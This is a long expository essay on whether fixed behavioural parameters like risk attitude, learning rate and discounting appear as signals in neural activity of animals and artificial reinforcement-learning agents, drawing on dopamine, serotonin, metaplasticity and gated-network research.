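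An agent could have one unit for a gamble's average payout and another for its standard deviation, a measure of spread, and value the gamble at the average minus half the standard deviation. For the 50% gamble, the average and standard deviation are both 50, so the value is again 25. This agent has a unit that encodes the gamble's risk, but its attitude to risk is the weight of −0.5 on the connection from that unit.

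Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, review further candidates. They point out that penalising variance treats uncertainty about good outcomes as no less undesirable than uncertainty about bad ones, and that an agent can instead maximise its average result over the worst part of the distribution. An agent that averages the worst two-thirds of outcomes also values the 50% gamble at 25. The certainty equivalents differ at other odds:

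| Mechanism | 25% chance of 100 | 50% chance of 100 | 75% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rates of 0.1 and 0.3 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Square-root utility, or noisy coding that halves distances | 6.25 | 25 | 56.25 |
| Average minus half the standard deviation | 3.3 | 25 | 53.3 |
| Average of the worst two-thirds of outcomes | 0 | 25 | 62.5 |

Some avoidance doesn't involve chance. Mahajan and Seymour describe a learning rule in which an agent values a future situation by mixing the values of the best and worst actions available there. If the best action is worth 100, the worst is worth 0, and the worst has a weight of 0.75, the agent values the situation at 25, because it expects to act badly there. Zorowitz and colleagues have used this rule to model anxiety. An observer who saw only the avoidance might well call the agent risk-averse.

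### Which mechanism fits people

The rule with two learning rates comes from machine learning, where Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed it in 2002 for agents that learn from single outcomes and have no model of the odds. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) gives the rule as one learning rate that the agent multiplies by 1 − κ after positive errors and by 1 + κ after negative ones, where κ is a constant between −1 and 1. The learner above has a rate of 0.2 and a κ of 0.5. Psychologists have adopted the rule as a model of human choice, and *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it for a task with three options.

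Niv, Edlund and colleagues, in *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain* (2012), had 16 people choose between slot machines while lying in a brain scanner. One machine always paid 20 cents, another always paid 40, two paid nothing, and a risky one paid 0 or 40 with equal probability. Nobody told the participants what the machines paid. Most came to prefer the sure 20 cents to the risky machine, though a few preferred the risk.

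One of the three explanations Niv and colleagues compared was the plain delta rule, which can produce risk aversion without any asymmetry. Suppose a learner with a learning rate of 0.5 values both machines at 20 and always picks the one with the higher estimate. A single loss on the risky machine lowers its estimate to 10. The learner then switches to the sure machine, so its estimate of the risky one stays too low. Earlier wins don't prevent this, because a win raises the estimate to 30 but the next loss lowers it to 15. The learner is risk-averse because its choices determine which outcomes it sees, and those outcomes determine its later choices. Niv and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely for their participants, partly because it can't produce risk-seeking. They had also included trials with only one machine available, which kept people's estimates of the risky machine up to date.

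The other two explanations, a curved utility function and separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, each add one parameter to the plain rule. The extra learning rate improved the fit significantly in 14 of the 16 people, and the utility parameter in only 6. The model with two rates fitted better than the utility model in 15 of the 16. The difference between a person's two rates correlated at 0.90 with how often that person chose the sure 20 cents. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fitted rates were determined by the same choices, and the utility parameter correlated with those choices about as strongly.

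The brain recordings allowed a further test. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, follows prediction errors, and when a machine appears, the error equals the value the person has learned for it. If curved utility explained risk aversion, a cautious person's signal for the sure 40 cents should be less than twice the signal for the sure 20. A learner with two learning rates values both amounts correctly, because a fixed payout soon stops producing errors, whatever the rates. Niv and colleagues concluded that curved utilities for sure amounts could not fully account for the risk sensitivity they saw, and that the learning process itself may be sensitive to variance.

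In the same signal, the risky machine's value relative to the sure 20 cents was lower in people who avoided the machine more. The recordings therefore showed a value that already included the person's attitude, like the 25 in the worked example. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) reports a similar result. It applies a utility function to the prediction error. The rule with two rates is a simple case, in which the function is one straight line for positive errors and a steeper one for negative errors. Values computed with a utility function correlated with activity in the striatum, cingulate cortex and insula, while standard values did not.

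A person's risk attitude isn't entirely fixed, however. Niv and colleagues' participants changed their preferences between sessions. Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021) predicted from a theory of the basal ganglia that positive prediction errors make people seek risk and negative ones make them avoid it. They report behavioural evidence for such a link in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*. To the extent that recent surprises shift a person's attitude, something in the brain has to change from trial to trial as well.

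### Dopamine neurons with different slopes

Niv and colleagues fitted one pair of learning rates to each person. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, found signs that each dopamine neuron has its own pair. They reanalysed recordings from the midbrains of mice that received water rewards of seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in random order. A dopamine neuron fires above its baseline rate when a reward is larger than a certain size, called the neuron's reversal point, and below that rate when the reward is smaller. The reversal point corresponds to the prediction with which rewards are compared.

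On the standard theory, all these neurons use the same prediction, the average reward, so they should all reverse at about the same reward size. But a reward of 5 microlitres significantly raised the firing of 13 of the 40 neurons and significantly lowered the firing of 10. Dabney and colleagues also measured how steeply each neuron's firing changed with reward size above and below its reversal point. On average, the upper slope made up 0.48 of the sum of the two, close to symmetry, but individual neurons differed reliably from one another. The neurons with relatively steep upper slopes tended to have high reversal points.

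The balance argument from the worked gamble explains this correlation. A neuron that gives extra weight to good surprises can be in balance only if good surprises are rare, which requires a high prediction. The learner with rates of 0.1 and 0.3 has a share of 0.25 and values the 50% gamble at 25. Shares of 0.5 and 0.75 would give values of 50 and 75. Together, many such neurons describe the whole distribution of possible rewards, which is why the theory is called "distributional". *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* notes that a code for the average alone would not produce these systematic differences between neurons.

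The asymmetry lies in how each neuron responds. A neuron's firing reflects a prediction error that it has already scaled, so a single response doesn't separate the error from its scaling, as with the error signal in the integrator circuit. An experimenter recovers the ratio of slopes by plotting responses to many rewards. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* notes that most theories had placed the asymmetry in learning rates downstream of the dopamine neurons, whereas these recordings place it in the firing itself. The paper derives the asymmetry from response curves whose constants differ between neurons. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* found comparable diversity in the anterior cingulate cortex. A neuron's degree of optimism with one set of stimuli predicted its optimism with another (a correlation of 0.41), as one would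 expect if optimism were a lasting property of the neuron.

The neurons' biases don't by themselves make a mouse risk-averse, because they may largely cancel if later stages weight all the neurons equally. Suppose three channels value the 50% gamble at 25, 50 and 75. Equal weights give 50, a neutral attitude, while weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 37.5, a risk-averse one. The channels' activity is the same in both cases, so the agent's risk attitude depends on the connections that read them out. Dabney and colleagues leave open how the code affects choices, so it is unknown whether animals' risk attitudes arise at this stage.

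### Attitudes that training put there

For artificial agents, researchers can set the attitude themselves and know exactly what the network receives. Delétang and colleagues gave their agents a risk setting β, with negative values for risk aversion, zero for neutrality and positive values for risk-seeking. During training they multiplied each prediction error δ by

2 / (1 + exp(−βδ))

With β = −1, the factor is 0.54 for an error of 1 and 1.46 for an error of −1, so a disappointment of this size counts 2.7 times as much in training as an equally large pleasant surprise. With β = 0, the factor is always 1. Delétang and colleagues proved that for normally distributed payouts, the estimate's equilibrium is the average plus β/2 times the variance. The equilibrium is different for other distributions, but in their test with evenly spread payouts, the estimate still rose with β.

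They trained five recurrent agents, with β set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In each episode, an agent made 20 choices between an option with a fixed payout and an option whose payouts varied around an average with a variance of 0.5. The fixed payout and the average were new in each episode, so the agent had to discover them. By the formula, an agent with β = −1 should value a single draw from the variable option 0.25 below its average, and an agent with β = 1 should value it 0.25 above.

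Delétang and colleagues then mapped the combinations of payouts at which each agent was nearly indifferent on its last choice. A neutral agent is indifferent where the fixed payout equals the average. As β increased, the region of indifference mostly moved from the risk-averse side of that line to the risk-seeking side. The agents did not match the formula exactly. The one with β = 0 was slightly risk-averse, which Delétang and colleagues attribute to random exploration during training. The two risk-averse agents chose erratically over a large range of payouts, and Delétang and colleagues had no clear explanation for this. They trained only one agent per setting, so chance differences between training runs may also have contributed to these deviations.

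The setting β was never an input to the agents' networks. On each trial, an agent's network received only its previous action and the resulting reward. In a second experiment, agents crossed a windy grid to reach a reward while trying to avoid water, and they saw only a map of the board. Agents trained with a low β took long detours away from the water, while those with a high β walked along its edge. The time spent in the water rose steadily with β.

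β entered only the training error, so it must have affected the trained agent through the weights. The weights can give a variable option a lower value without any separate signal for caution, so nothing in this set-up required a unit whose activity stays at a level that depends on β. Training could still have produced one, since it can produce constant activations, and in some fine-tuned language models a risk attitude does show up as a constant shift.

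Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, did much the same with patience. Their agents watched noisy dots drift left or right and decided at each moment whether to answer or to keep watching. A correct answer earned a reward of 1. The researchers varied γ, the share of a reward's worth that remains after a delay of one time step. (They call γ the discount rate, but a higher γ means less discounting and a more patient agent.)

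A simple model built for comparison was right 80.3% of the time after one sample of motion, 86.2% after two and 89.1% after three. An agent with these accuracies should wait for the second sample if γ × 0.862 exceeds 0.803, which requires a γ above about 0.93. Waiting for the third requires a γ above about 0.97. An agent with γ = 0.95 should therefore answer after two samples, and one with γ = 0.99 should wait for at least a third.

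The trained agents differed in this direction, with those trained with a higher γ responding more accurately and more slowly (15 agents per setting). The discounting did not bias them towards either side. Their networks received the last four frames of the display, two signals marking whether the task was on or off, the previous action and the previous reward. Again, γ was not among the inputs. It affected only the calculations that adjusted the weights, and Wispinski and colleagues froze the weights before testing.

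A representative agent had units whose activity built up as evidence accumulated, and it apparently responded once that activity reached a threshold. Such an agent can be more patient simply by having a higher threshold, without any unit signalling γ.

Besides choosing actions, each network estimates its future discounted reward, and this estimate does depend on γ. A guaranteed reward one step away should make it equal γ. But an estimate of 0.9 could come from a guaranteed reward one step away with γ = 0.9, or from a 90% chance of an immediate reward with any γ. The output is a value estimate, and γ affects it much as the risk attitude affects the estimate of 25.

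### Agents that receive the setting as an input

An engineer could instead train a single network to behave cautiously or boldly by supplying the risk setting as an extra input and varying it between episodes. The weights are then the same for every setting. If the network is to choose differently in two episodes with identical rewards, the difference has to come from its activations.

The rule with two learning rates shows what such a network could compute. With a base rate of 0.2, it is equivalent to

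V ← V + 0.2 × (δ − κ|δ|)

where |δ| is the size of the error regardless of sign. If κ is the activity of a unit, it multiplies the size of each error and subtracts the product from the error. With κ = 0.5, the value of the 50% gamble settles around 25. With κ = 0 it settles around 50, and with κ = −0.5 around 75. This unit encodes the risk attitude in the full sense. If the network receives κ only at the start of an episode, it also has to store it, for example on a line attractor, until the last choice that depends on it.

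Even then, the network needs to carry only as much of the setting as its choices require. Suppose one agent watches the dots, receives γ as an input and has the accuracy of Wispinski and colleagues' comparison model. It should answer after two samples whether γ is 0.94 or 0.96, so it could store the number two and discard γ.

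## When does a parameter have to become a signal?

An agent that receives its risk setting as an input has to carry the setting in its activity. Animals don't receive their learning rate as an input, yet people, monkeys, rats and mice all learn faster when the world is changing than when it is stable. If an agent changes its own learning rate in this way, something inside it has to change too.

### Two histories and one estimate

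Suppose an agent values a slot machine at 0.5 after each of two different histories of plays, and the machine then pays out. If the agent raises its estimate to 0.67 after one history and to 0.56 after the other, its internal state must already have differed before the payout, because the estimate and the payout were the same in both cases.

Let s be everything in the agent that lasts from one trial to the next, including its activations and the strengths and chemistry of its synapses. The new estimate is a function F(s, r) of this state and the reward r. If F(s₁, r) and F(s₂, r) differ, then s₁ and s₂ differ. Similarly, if the agent is noisy and the two histories lead to different distributions of new estimates with the same reward, they must have led to different distributions of states.

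The argument requires the agent's other inputs to be the same and its estimates to be equal. If a lamp lit up whenever payouts were unstable, the difference would be in the environment. If the learning rate depends on the estimate itself, as it does in Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues' synaptic circuit, it can vary without any extra state.

An exact running average meets both conditions. To keep V equal to the average of all outcomes so far, a learner must change it by 1/n of the prediction error on the nth play, so its learning rate is 1 on the first play, then 1/2, then 1/3. Suppose one learner has seen one win and one loss, and another has seen four wins and four losses, so both have V = 0.5. If each then wins, the average becomes 2/3 (0.67) for the first learner and 5/9 (0.56) for the second. Each learner therefore has to store the number of plays, or something from which it can be calculated.

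A learner with a constant rate of 0.2 would move from 0.5 to 0.6 in both cases. It only has to remember its estimate, and a leak or a connection can supply the rate.

### The extra state need not report a rate

A learner could keep the running average V by counting wins in one unit and losses in another, then dividing the wins by the total. A payout always adds 1 to the win count, which raises V from 1/2 to 2/3 after one win and one loss, but only from 1/2 to 5/9 after four of each. The learning rate falls exactly as it should, although the learner never computes a rate or a prediction error. Neither unit represents the rate, and an experimenter could work it out only from both together. The win unit, for example, has an activation of 4 after four wins in eight plays, when the next rate is 1/9, and also after four wins in forty plays, when it is 1/41.

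A transformer could do the same without a counter. If an attention layer weights all n past outcomes in its input equally, each receives a weight of 1/n, because softmax makes the weights add up to 1. The two histories then differ simply in how many outcomes the sequence contains.

A learner with two constant learning rates can behave as if it had a single rate that varies. For example, a learner might update a fast estimate at a rate of 0.5 and a slow estimate at 0.1, and act on their average. After many losses and a couple of recent wins, the fast estimate might be 0.75 and the slow one 0.25. After many wins and a couple of recent losses, the values might be reversed. The learner values the machine at 0.5 in both cases, but a payout raises that value to 0.6 after the recent wins and to 0.7 after the recent losses. The effective learning rate is therefore 0.2 in the first case and 0.4 in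 the second, although no part of the learner has either rate.

The argument therefore shows that some state differs, but not what that state represents or where it is. Neuroscientists have proposed several candidates for that state.

### Signals of volatility

The best learning rate depends on volatility, which is how often, or how much, the payout odds change. *Metaplasticity as a Neural Substrate for Adaptive Learning and Choice under Uncertainty* (Farashahi, Donahue and colleagues, 2017) simulated a delta-rule learner that chose between two options with payout probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The best constant rate was higher when the probabilities swapped every 20 trials than when they swapped every 80. It was slightly lower when the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, because individual outcomes are then weaker evidence of which option is better.

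An agent could estimate volatility from its recent experience and derive its learning rate from the estimate. *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) found that people's choices reflected volatility much as an optimal statistical model's would. When people saw the outcome of a trial, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the frontal lobes, followed the model's volatility estimate. Differences in this signal between people also predicted differences in their learning rates.

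Volatility is a latent variable, so a signal for it within a single brain is unsurprising. But volatility differs from the learning rate, and a further stage has to convert one into the other. People may differ in that conversion. Brain scans also can't show that later stages use the signal, so the result doesn't establish encoding in the full sense.

Volatility is difficult to estimate because a large prediction error can mean either that the odds have changed, in which case the agent should learn faster, or only that the payouts are noisy, in which case it should learn more slowly. People adapt to changes in volatility but respond poorly to changes in noise, apparently because they mistake some of the noise for volatility.

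### Neuromodulators

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine, are chemicals that relatively small groups of neurons release over large areas of the brain, where they alter how other neurons respond. In 2002 Kenji Doya proposed that each of these four carries one term of a learning algorithm. Dopamine would carry the prediction error, acetylcholine the learning rate, noradrenaline the randomness of choice, and serotonin the time scale over which the animal considers future rewards. If he is right, chemical signals carry the last three terms, which are all behavioural parameters.

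A chemical that reaches many synapses at once is well suited to scaling all their updates by a common factor, and it could also hold that factor constant. A steady level of acetylcholine would be a signal for a fixed learning rate, but a fixed number of acetylcholine receptors would have the same effect on learning without being a signal. Doya's proposal is thus a claim about how brains happen to work, since the delta rule would permit other arrangements.

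Funamizu, Ito, Doya and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate*, found that rats' uncertainty about the value of their options affected how fast they learned. They hypothesised that the anterior cingulate cortex could produce this effect through its connections to the brain's main sources of noradrenaline and acetylcholine. They based this hypothesis on other researchers' work on the anatomy and chemistry of these regions.

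The most direct evidence so far concerns serotonin, to which Doya had given a different role. Grossman, Bari and Cohen (2022), in *Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty*, studied mice that foraged for rewards with changing odds. The mice's choices depended on two forms of uncertainty, which the researchers estimated with a model that adjusts its own learning rate. Expected uncertainty remains even when an animal knows the odds, while unexpected uncertainty arises when the odds may have changed. For example, an animal that correctly expects a payout with probability 0.8 will make an error of 0.2 on most trials and 0.8 on the rest, or 0.32 on average. A single loss is not unusual, but a run of losses raises the recent average error well above 0.32, which suggests that the odds have changed.

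Serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe, a cluster of cells in the brainstem, tracked both forms of uncertainty. When Grossman and colleagues temporarily inhibited these neurons, the mice's learning changed as the model predicted for an animal that could no longer adjust its learning rate. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it suggests that the neurons carry quantities the brain uses to set the learning rate. It doesn't show that any neuron's firing equals the rate.

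Stimulation experiments provide similar but more limited evidence. In *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards*, Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues (2018) report that stimulating serotonin neurons in mice can increase how much the animals learn from the outcomes of their choices, but they found this effect only on choices that followed a long pause between trials. A signal that set the learning rate everywhere in the brain should have had a more general effect.

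Researchers also disagree about what these neurons normally signal. Harkin, Grossman and colleagues argue in *Serotonin predictively encodes value* that theories based on reward, surprise or uncertainty each explain only part of the neurons' activity, and that a prediction of total future reward explains it better. Two of them, Grossman and Cohen, had also worked on the uncertainty experiments. If the theory is right, serotonin could affect how fast a mouse learns even though the neurons mainly signal predicted future reward.

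### Rats that learned faster while their dopamine signal stayed the same

Dopamine is the usual candidate for the prediction error signal. It could carry the error alone, with the synapses that receive it applying the learning rate, or it could carry the error already multiplied by the learning rate. If the rate never changes, researchers can't tell from a recording which of these dopamine carries, because the product is always the same multiple of the error.

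Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024), in *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, got around this with a task in which the rate does change. A rat started each trial by poking its nose into a port. A tone then signalled a water reward of 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 microlitres, which arrived after an unpredictable delay or, on 15% to 25% of trials, not at all. The rat could wait or give up and start again. The task switched without notice between blocks with only the three smallest rewards, blocks with only the three largest, and mixed blocks with all five.

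Rats took longer to start a trial when recent offers had been small, so the starting time measured how much they expected. In 347 rats, this measure changed quickly just after a switch to a mixed block and more slowly later. When Mah and colleagues fitted the delta rule separately to the first and last ten trials of mixed blocks, the learning rate was significantly higher for the early trials.

They compared three explanations for the change. The rate might depend on the size of the offered reward, the size of the last prediction error, or how much the rat has just revised its belief about which block it is in. Large rewards and large errors are about as common early in a mixed block as late, so they can't easily explain why starting times varied more in the early trials. Belief revision can explain this, because beliefs change most just after a switch.

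Mah and colleagues also made a comparison that comes close to the two-histories argument. They grouped trials with similar estimated prediction errors by how much the rat's inferred belief had changed. The rats adjusted their starting times more when the belief had changed a lot. The error alone did not determine the update, so the rats must have retained something else about the recent past.

In 14 rats, the researchers also measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens with a fluorescent sensor. The response to the tone behaved like a prediction error: it increased with the size of the offer, and an offer of 20 microlitres evoked more dopamine in blocks of small rewards than in blocks of large ones. If dopamine carried the product of the learning rate and the error, the response to a given error should have been larger early in a mixed block, when the learning rate was higher.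 Doubling the learning rate, for example, should have doubled the response. In 994 recording sessions, the slope relating dopamine to the error did not differ significantly between early and late trials, for either positive or negative errors.

The finding is evidence against one location for the changing rate, but not against the others. Mah and colleagues suggest that serotonin or acetylcholine may act together with dopamine at the synapses. Dopamine did reflect some of the rats' beliefs. A rat's dopamine level gradually fell while it waited, and the dopamine response when the water became available was larger after a longer wait, as one would expect if the rat increasingly suspected that no reward was coming.

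The recordings covered only one part of the striatum, and dopamine signals vary considerably between its regions. All the rats were also experts at the task. Mah and colleagues point out that Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) concluded that dopamine in the same area sets the rate of learning, but in animals still learning the task. Both results may be correct for their own phase of learning. Mah and colleagues' paper appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Cell Reports* in October 2024, following a preprint titled *Mesolimbic dopamine encodes reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*.

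### Synapses that change how easily they change

The extra state might never appear in any neuron's firing before the reward arrives. Synapses can change in ways that leave their current strength the same but alter how readily it will change later, which neuroscientists call metaplasticity.

Suppose that 100 synapses, each either weak or strong, store the value of an option, and that V is the share that are strong. Weak synapses come in two kinds. After a payout, a shallow one becomes strong with probability 0.4, and a deep one with probability 0.1. Let 50 synapses be strong, so that V = 0.5. If 40 of the weak synapses are shallow and 10 are deep, a payout will strengthen 17 on average and raise V to 0.67. If 10 are shallow and 40 are deep, it will strengthen 8 on average and raise V to 0.58. The neurons that receive these synapses fire identically in the two cases before the payout, so an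 experimenter who recorded every neuron until then would find no difference between the fast learner and the slow one.

In *Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses*, Iigaya (2016) built a decision network with synapses of this type. With ordinary synapses that changed at a rate of 0.002, the network chose reliably but failed to adjust to a sudden change in the odds. At 0.2 it adjusted, but its choices were noisy. Metaplastic synapses gradually became less changeable in a stable environment, which reduced the noise. But the longer the environment had been stable, the longer the network took to adapt when the odds reversed.

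Iigaya solved this by adding a surprise detector, a second set of synapses that tracks rewards over several time scales, each with its own constant rate. When the estimates for different time scales disagree by much more than usual, the detector sends a signal that makes the decision synapses more changeable. This signal indicates an event, while the current rate at which the decision synapses change is a property of those synapses, even after the signal has ended.

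Farashahi and colleagues dispute that such a detector is necessary. They argue that Iigaya used a synapse model designed for preserving memories, which lacks transitions that make a synapse easier to change without altering its strength. Their own model includes them. With one set of parameters and no surprise signal, it performed only slightly worse than delta-rule learners whose rates the researchers had optimised separately for each of ten environments. A statistical model designed to detect changes in the odds did better than all of them. Khorsand and Soltani (2017), in *Optimal structure of metaplasticity for adaptive learning*, later found that the best models of this kind keep many synapses in "reservoir" states and let rewards change a synapse's strength only in "buffer" states. This limits noise without slowing learning much.

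Farashahi and colleagues tested their model on choices that monkeys had made between two coloured targets whose payout probabilities switched from time to time. They fitted eight models to about 53,000 trials and used them to predict about 13,000 others. The two metaplastic models predicted the choices best in both stable and volatile conditions, and the two Bayesian models, which calculate the probability that the odds have changed, did worst. The fitted learning rate for rewards on the better target rose during a block, while the rate for rewards on the worse target fell. The metaplastic model predicts this because repeated success makes the few remaining weak synapses shallow and the strong ones deep.

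The data are behavioural and include no recordings of the monkeys' synapses. One of the two successful models was a simplified version that specified only how the learning rates change over time, so its success doesn't favour synapses over any other mechanism that would produce the same rates.

Farashahi and colleagues also used the model to add together the sizes of the changes that a reward on the better option and a reward on the worse option would each cause. For a wide range of parameters, this sum correlated from trial to trial with a Bayesian model's volatility estimate, although the metaplastic synapses never estimate volatility. The volatility-related activity that Behrens and colleagues found in the anterior cingulate cortex might therefore be a by-product of learning at an adjustable rate rather than the cause of the adjustment.

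### Noise as a source of flexibility

Errors in the agent's own computations might even help it adapt to change. For example, an agent might be trying to work out which of two machines is the good one, knowing that the good one pays with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2. Each win on a machine multiplies the odds that it is the good one by 4, and each loss divides them by 4. After ten more wins than losses, an exact reasoner that assumed the machines never change would give odds of about a million to one. It would then need ten more losses than wins to return to even odds. If imprecise computation had kept its odds down to 16 to 1, two losses would be enough.

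On one account of human learning, the imprecision grows with the size of the revision, just as people make larger errors when judging heavier weights or brighter lights. A surprising outcome causes a large and therefore noisy revision, which makes the agent less certain and more responsive to whatever comes next. In simulations, these agents adapted almost optimally at any level of volatility without inferring it. The account also explained people's choices in changing environments better than models that do infer volatility.

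The two-histories argument still applies when there is noise. Here the two histories leave the agent with different beliefs, including different degrees of certainty, and its certainty determines how far the next outcome shifts those beliefs. But the agent doesn't need a separate variable for volatility or the learning rate.

### A gate is a rate

Some artificial networks, by contrast, do have a unit whose activation is the learning rate. In a gated recurrent unit, a common type of recurrent network, each stored value h follows

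h ← (1 − z)h + z × (new content)

If the new content is the reward, this is the rearranged delta rule with z in place of a. The update gate z is an activation between 0 and 1, which the network computes at every step by passing a weighted sum of its inputs and stored values, plus a constant called the bias, through the logistic function. (Some software reverses the roles of z and 1 − z, in which case z is the retention.)

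A gate makes the running average easy to implement. If another unit stores the natural logarithm of the number of plays so far, n, and connects to the gate with a weight of −1, the logistic function gives z = 1/(1 + n), which is the right rate for the next play. After two plays, the stored value is 0.69 and the gate opens to 1/3. After eight, the stored value is 2.08 and the gate opens to 1/9. The gate is a signal for the rate in the full sense, since its activity varies with the rate and directly scales the update. But the network computes z anew at each step, so the memory that distinguishes the two histories must be in the stored values rather than in the gate.

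Now suppose all the weights into the gate are zero and its bias is −1.386. The logistic function turns this bias into a gate value of 0.2 on every trial, so the gate unit carries a fixed parameter, much like the hypothetical unit with a constant activity of 0.2 in the first section. Gated networks are therefore an exception to any claim that fixed parameters never appear in activations. But the exception comes from the architecture, which computes a gate whether or not the task needs one. A single leaky unit with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would behave identically without a gate.

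Even in a gated network, z is the update rate of only one stored value. The agent's estimate may depend on many stored values, each with its own gate, and on the connections between them. So the learning rate that a psychologist would fit to the agent's choices need not match the value of any gate.

### Agents with frozen weights

The two-histories argument is more specific for a trained network with frozen weights. A brain could hold the extra state in its synapses, but in such a network only the activations can change between trials. If the size of the update depends on more than the estimate and the inputs, the activations must hold whatever else it depends on.

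*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) is the classic demonstration. They trained a gated network on a task modelled on that of Behrens and colleagues, with periods of stable and of volatile payouts, and then froze its weights. The fitted learning rate was higher in the volatile periods, as it had been in their earlier recurrent network. Training rewarded good choices and did not explicitly require an adjustable rate, but a single rate would have been a poor compromise in that environment.

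A higher fitted rate in volatile periods suggests extra state but does not prove it, because the rate might depend on the estimate alone, as it does in the synaptic foraging circuit. To test this, a researcher could compare trials on which the network has the same estimate and receives the same reward after different histories. If its updates differ, the activations contain extra state. This could be a volatility estimate, a pair of fast and slow estimates, or a pattern spread over many units that matches no term in a psychologist's model.

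Later work suggests that flexible rates are not limited to one type of network or to the conditions of training. *Softmax ≥ Linear* compared trained transformers with explicit algorithms and found that transformers with softmax attention seem to adapt their step size to the context. Researchers have also trained networks with a moderate amount of noise in their computations. These networks showed the hallmarks of optimal inference in uncertain conditions they had not met in training, as people did on similar problems, whereas networks with noise-free computations did not. The noise shaped the weights during training and affected how activity unfolded afterwards.

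### Constants one level up

A parameter has to become a signal only if the agent must make different updates from the same estimate and the same input, and can store the difference only in its activity. Even then, the activity needs to contain only enough information to produce the right updates. A unit that encodes the rate could provide this information, as could a count, a level of confidence or a comparison between two estimates.

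The rule that adjusts a rate has constants of its own. Njaradi, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, consider a network that can choose how fast to adjust its weights while it learns a task, but pays a cost of βμ² for learning at a rate of μ. If it values present and future rewards equally, its best rate at time t is

μ = √((P(T) − P(t)) / β)

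where P(t) is its present performance and P(T) the performance it will have reached by the end. Suppose β = 10 and two learners both perform at 0.5. One expects to finish at 0.9 and should learn at a rate of 0.2. The other expects to finish at 0.6 and should learn at 0.1. What has to differ between them is an expectation, which Njaradi and colleagues suggest an animal could base on memories of similar tasks.

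The cost β is the same for both learners and at all times, so it can be built into the way each learner converts expectations into a rate, just as a constant learning rate can be built into a leak. The same is true of the transition probabilities of Farashahi and colleagues' synapses and the weights into a gate. An agent could make one of these constants adjustable too by adding more state, but the rule for adjusting it would again contain constants that no signal needs to carry.

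## Why can searching activations for a fixed parameter be a category error?

In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a visitor to Oxford who sees colleges, libraries, laboratories and playing fields, and then asks where the university is. The university consists of the places he has already seen and the way they work together, so there is no other building to show him. Ryle called this error a category mistake, which is to look for something among things of the wrong type. EBSCO's *The Concept of Mind by Gilbert Ryle* mentions another of his examples, in which someone supposes that team spirit is real in the same way as the fielders and umpires. Ryle thought people who use a word correctly in everyday situations can still make this mistake when they think abstractly.

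Someone who records a leaky unit and looks for the learning rate among its activations seems to make a category error. If the unit multiplies its previous activation by 0.8 and adds 0.2 times the outcome, the learning rate is 0.2. That number describes how the activation changes, but the search treats it as if it were another activation.

Whether the search is a category error depends on what the researcher is looking for. But most researchers search by correlation, which is poorly suited to finding constants even when a unit does encode one.

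### A constant has nothing to correlate with

A correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. If an agent's learning rate is 0.2 on every trial, its standard deviation is zero, and so is its covariance with any neuron's firing. The correlation is therefore 0/0, which is undefined, as is Pohl and colleagues' measure of sensitivity.

Regression has the same problem. A researcher might model a neuron's firing on each trial as α + β × (learning rate), plus noise, and test whether β differs from zero. If the neuron fires five times a second on average and the learning rate is 0.2, then α = 3 and β = 10 predict this average, as do α = 5 and β = 0. More trials won't help, because every trial has the same learning rate. Many analyses also subtract the average from each predictor first, which makes a constant predictor zero on every trial.

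Halpern and Gureckis (2026), in *Getting blood from a stone*, distinguish cognitive states, which vary within a person, from traits, which vary only between people. Researchers usually regress brain activity on states trial by trial, and correlate traits with brain measures across people. The same parameter can be a state in one model and a trait in another. In some models the learning rate changes during a task, and researchers use it to predict brain activity trial by trial (*Comparative Analysis of Behavioral Models for Adaptive Learning in Changing Environments*). *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* compares a model with a fixed weight on Pavlovian (roughly, reflexive) tendencies with one in which the weight adapts. Only the adaptive weight gives researchers a series of values to compare with brain signals.

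A researcher who wants to use such a series should first check that the parameter varies. *Leave-One-Trial-Out, LOTO, a general approach to link single-trial parameters of cognitive models* includes a test for this. In one example, the discount rate and decision threshold of simulated participants varied from trial to trial. The test compared the method's fit to these data with its fit to 1,000 simulated data sets in which both parameters were constant. Only 19 of the 1,000 gave a better fit, which is good evidence of variation, although the test can't show which of the two parameters varied.

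### Units in different agents

A learning rate that is fixed within each agent still varies between agents, so researchers can correlate it with unit activations across agents. But they have to decide which unit in one agent to compare with which unit in another.

Unit 17 in one artificial network generally has no particular relation to unit 17 in another network trained separately. Renumbering a network's units and moving their connections with them doesn't change its behaviour, and a network of 100 units can be numbered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways. Two networks with the same learning rate can also differ in more than the order of their units. In the two-unit network, several different pairs of self-weight and cross-weight gave the same rate. If a researcher nonetheless tests each of 100 numbered units for a correlation with the learning rate across networks, about five will pass the usual 5% threshold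 by chance.

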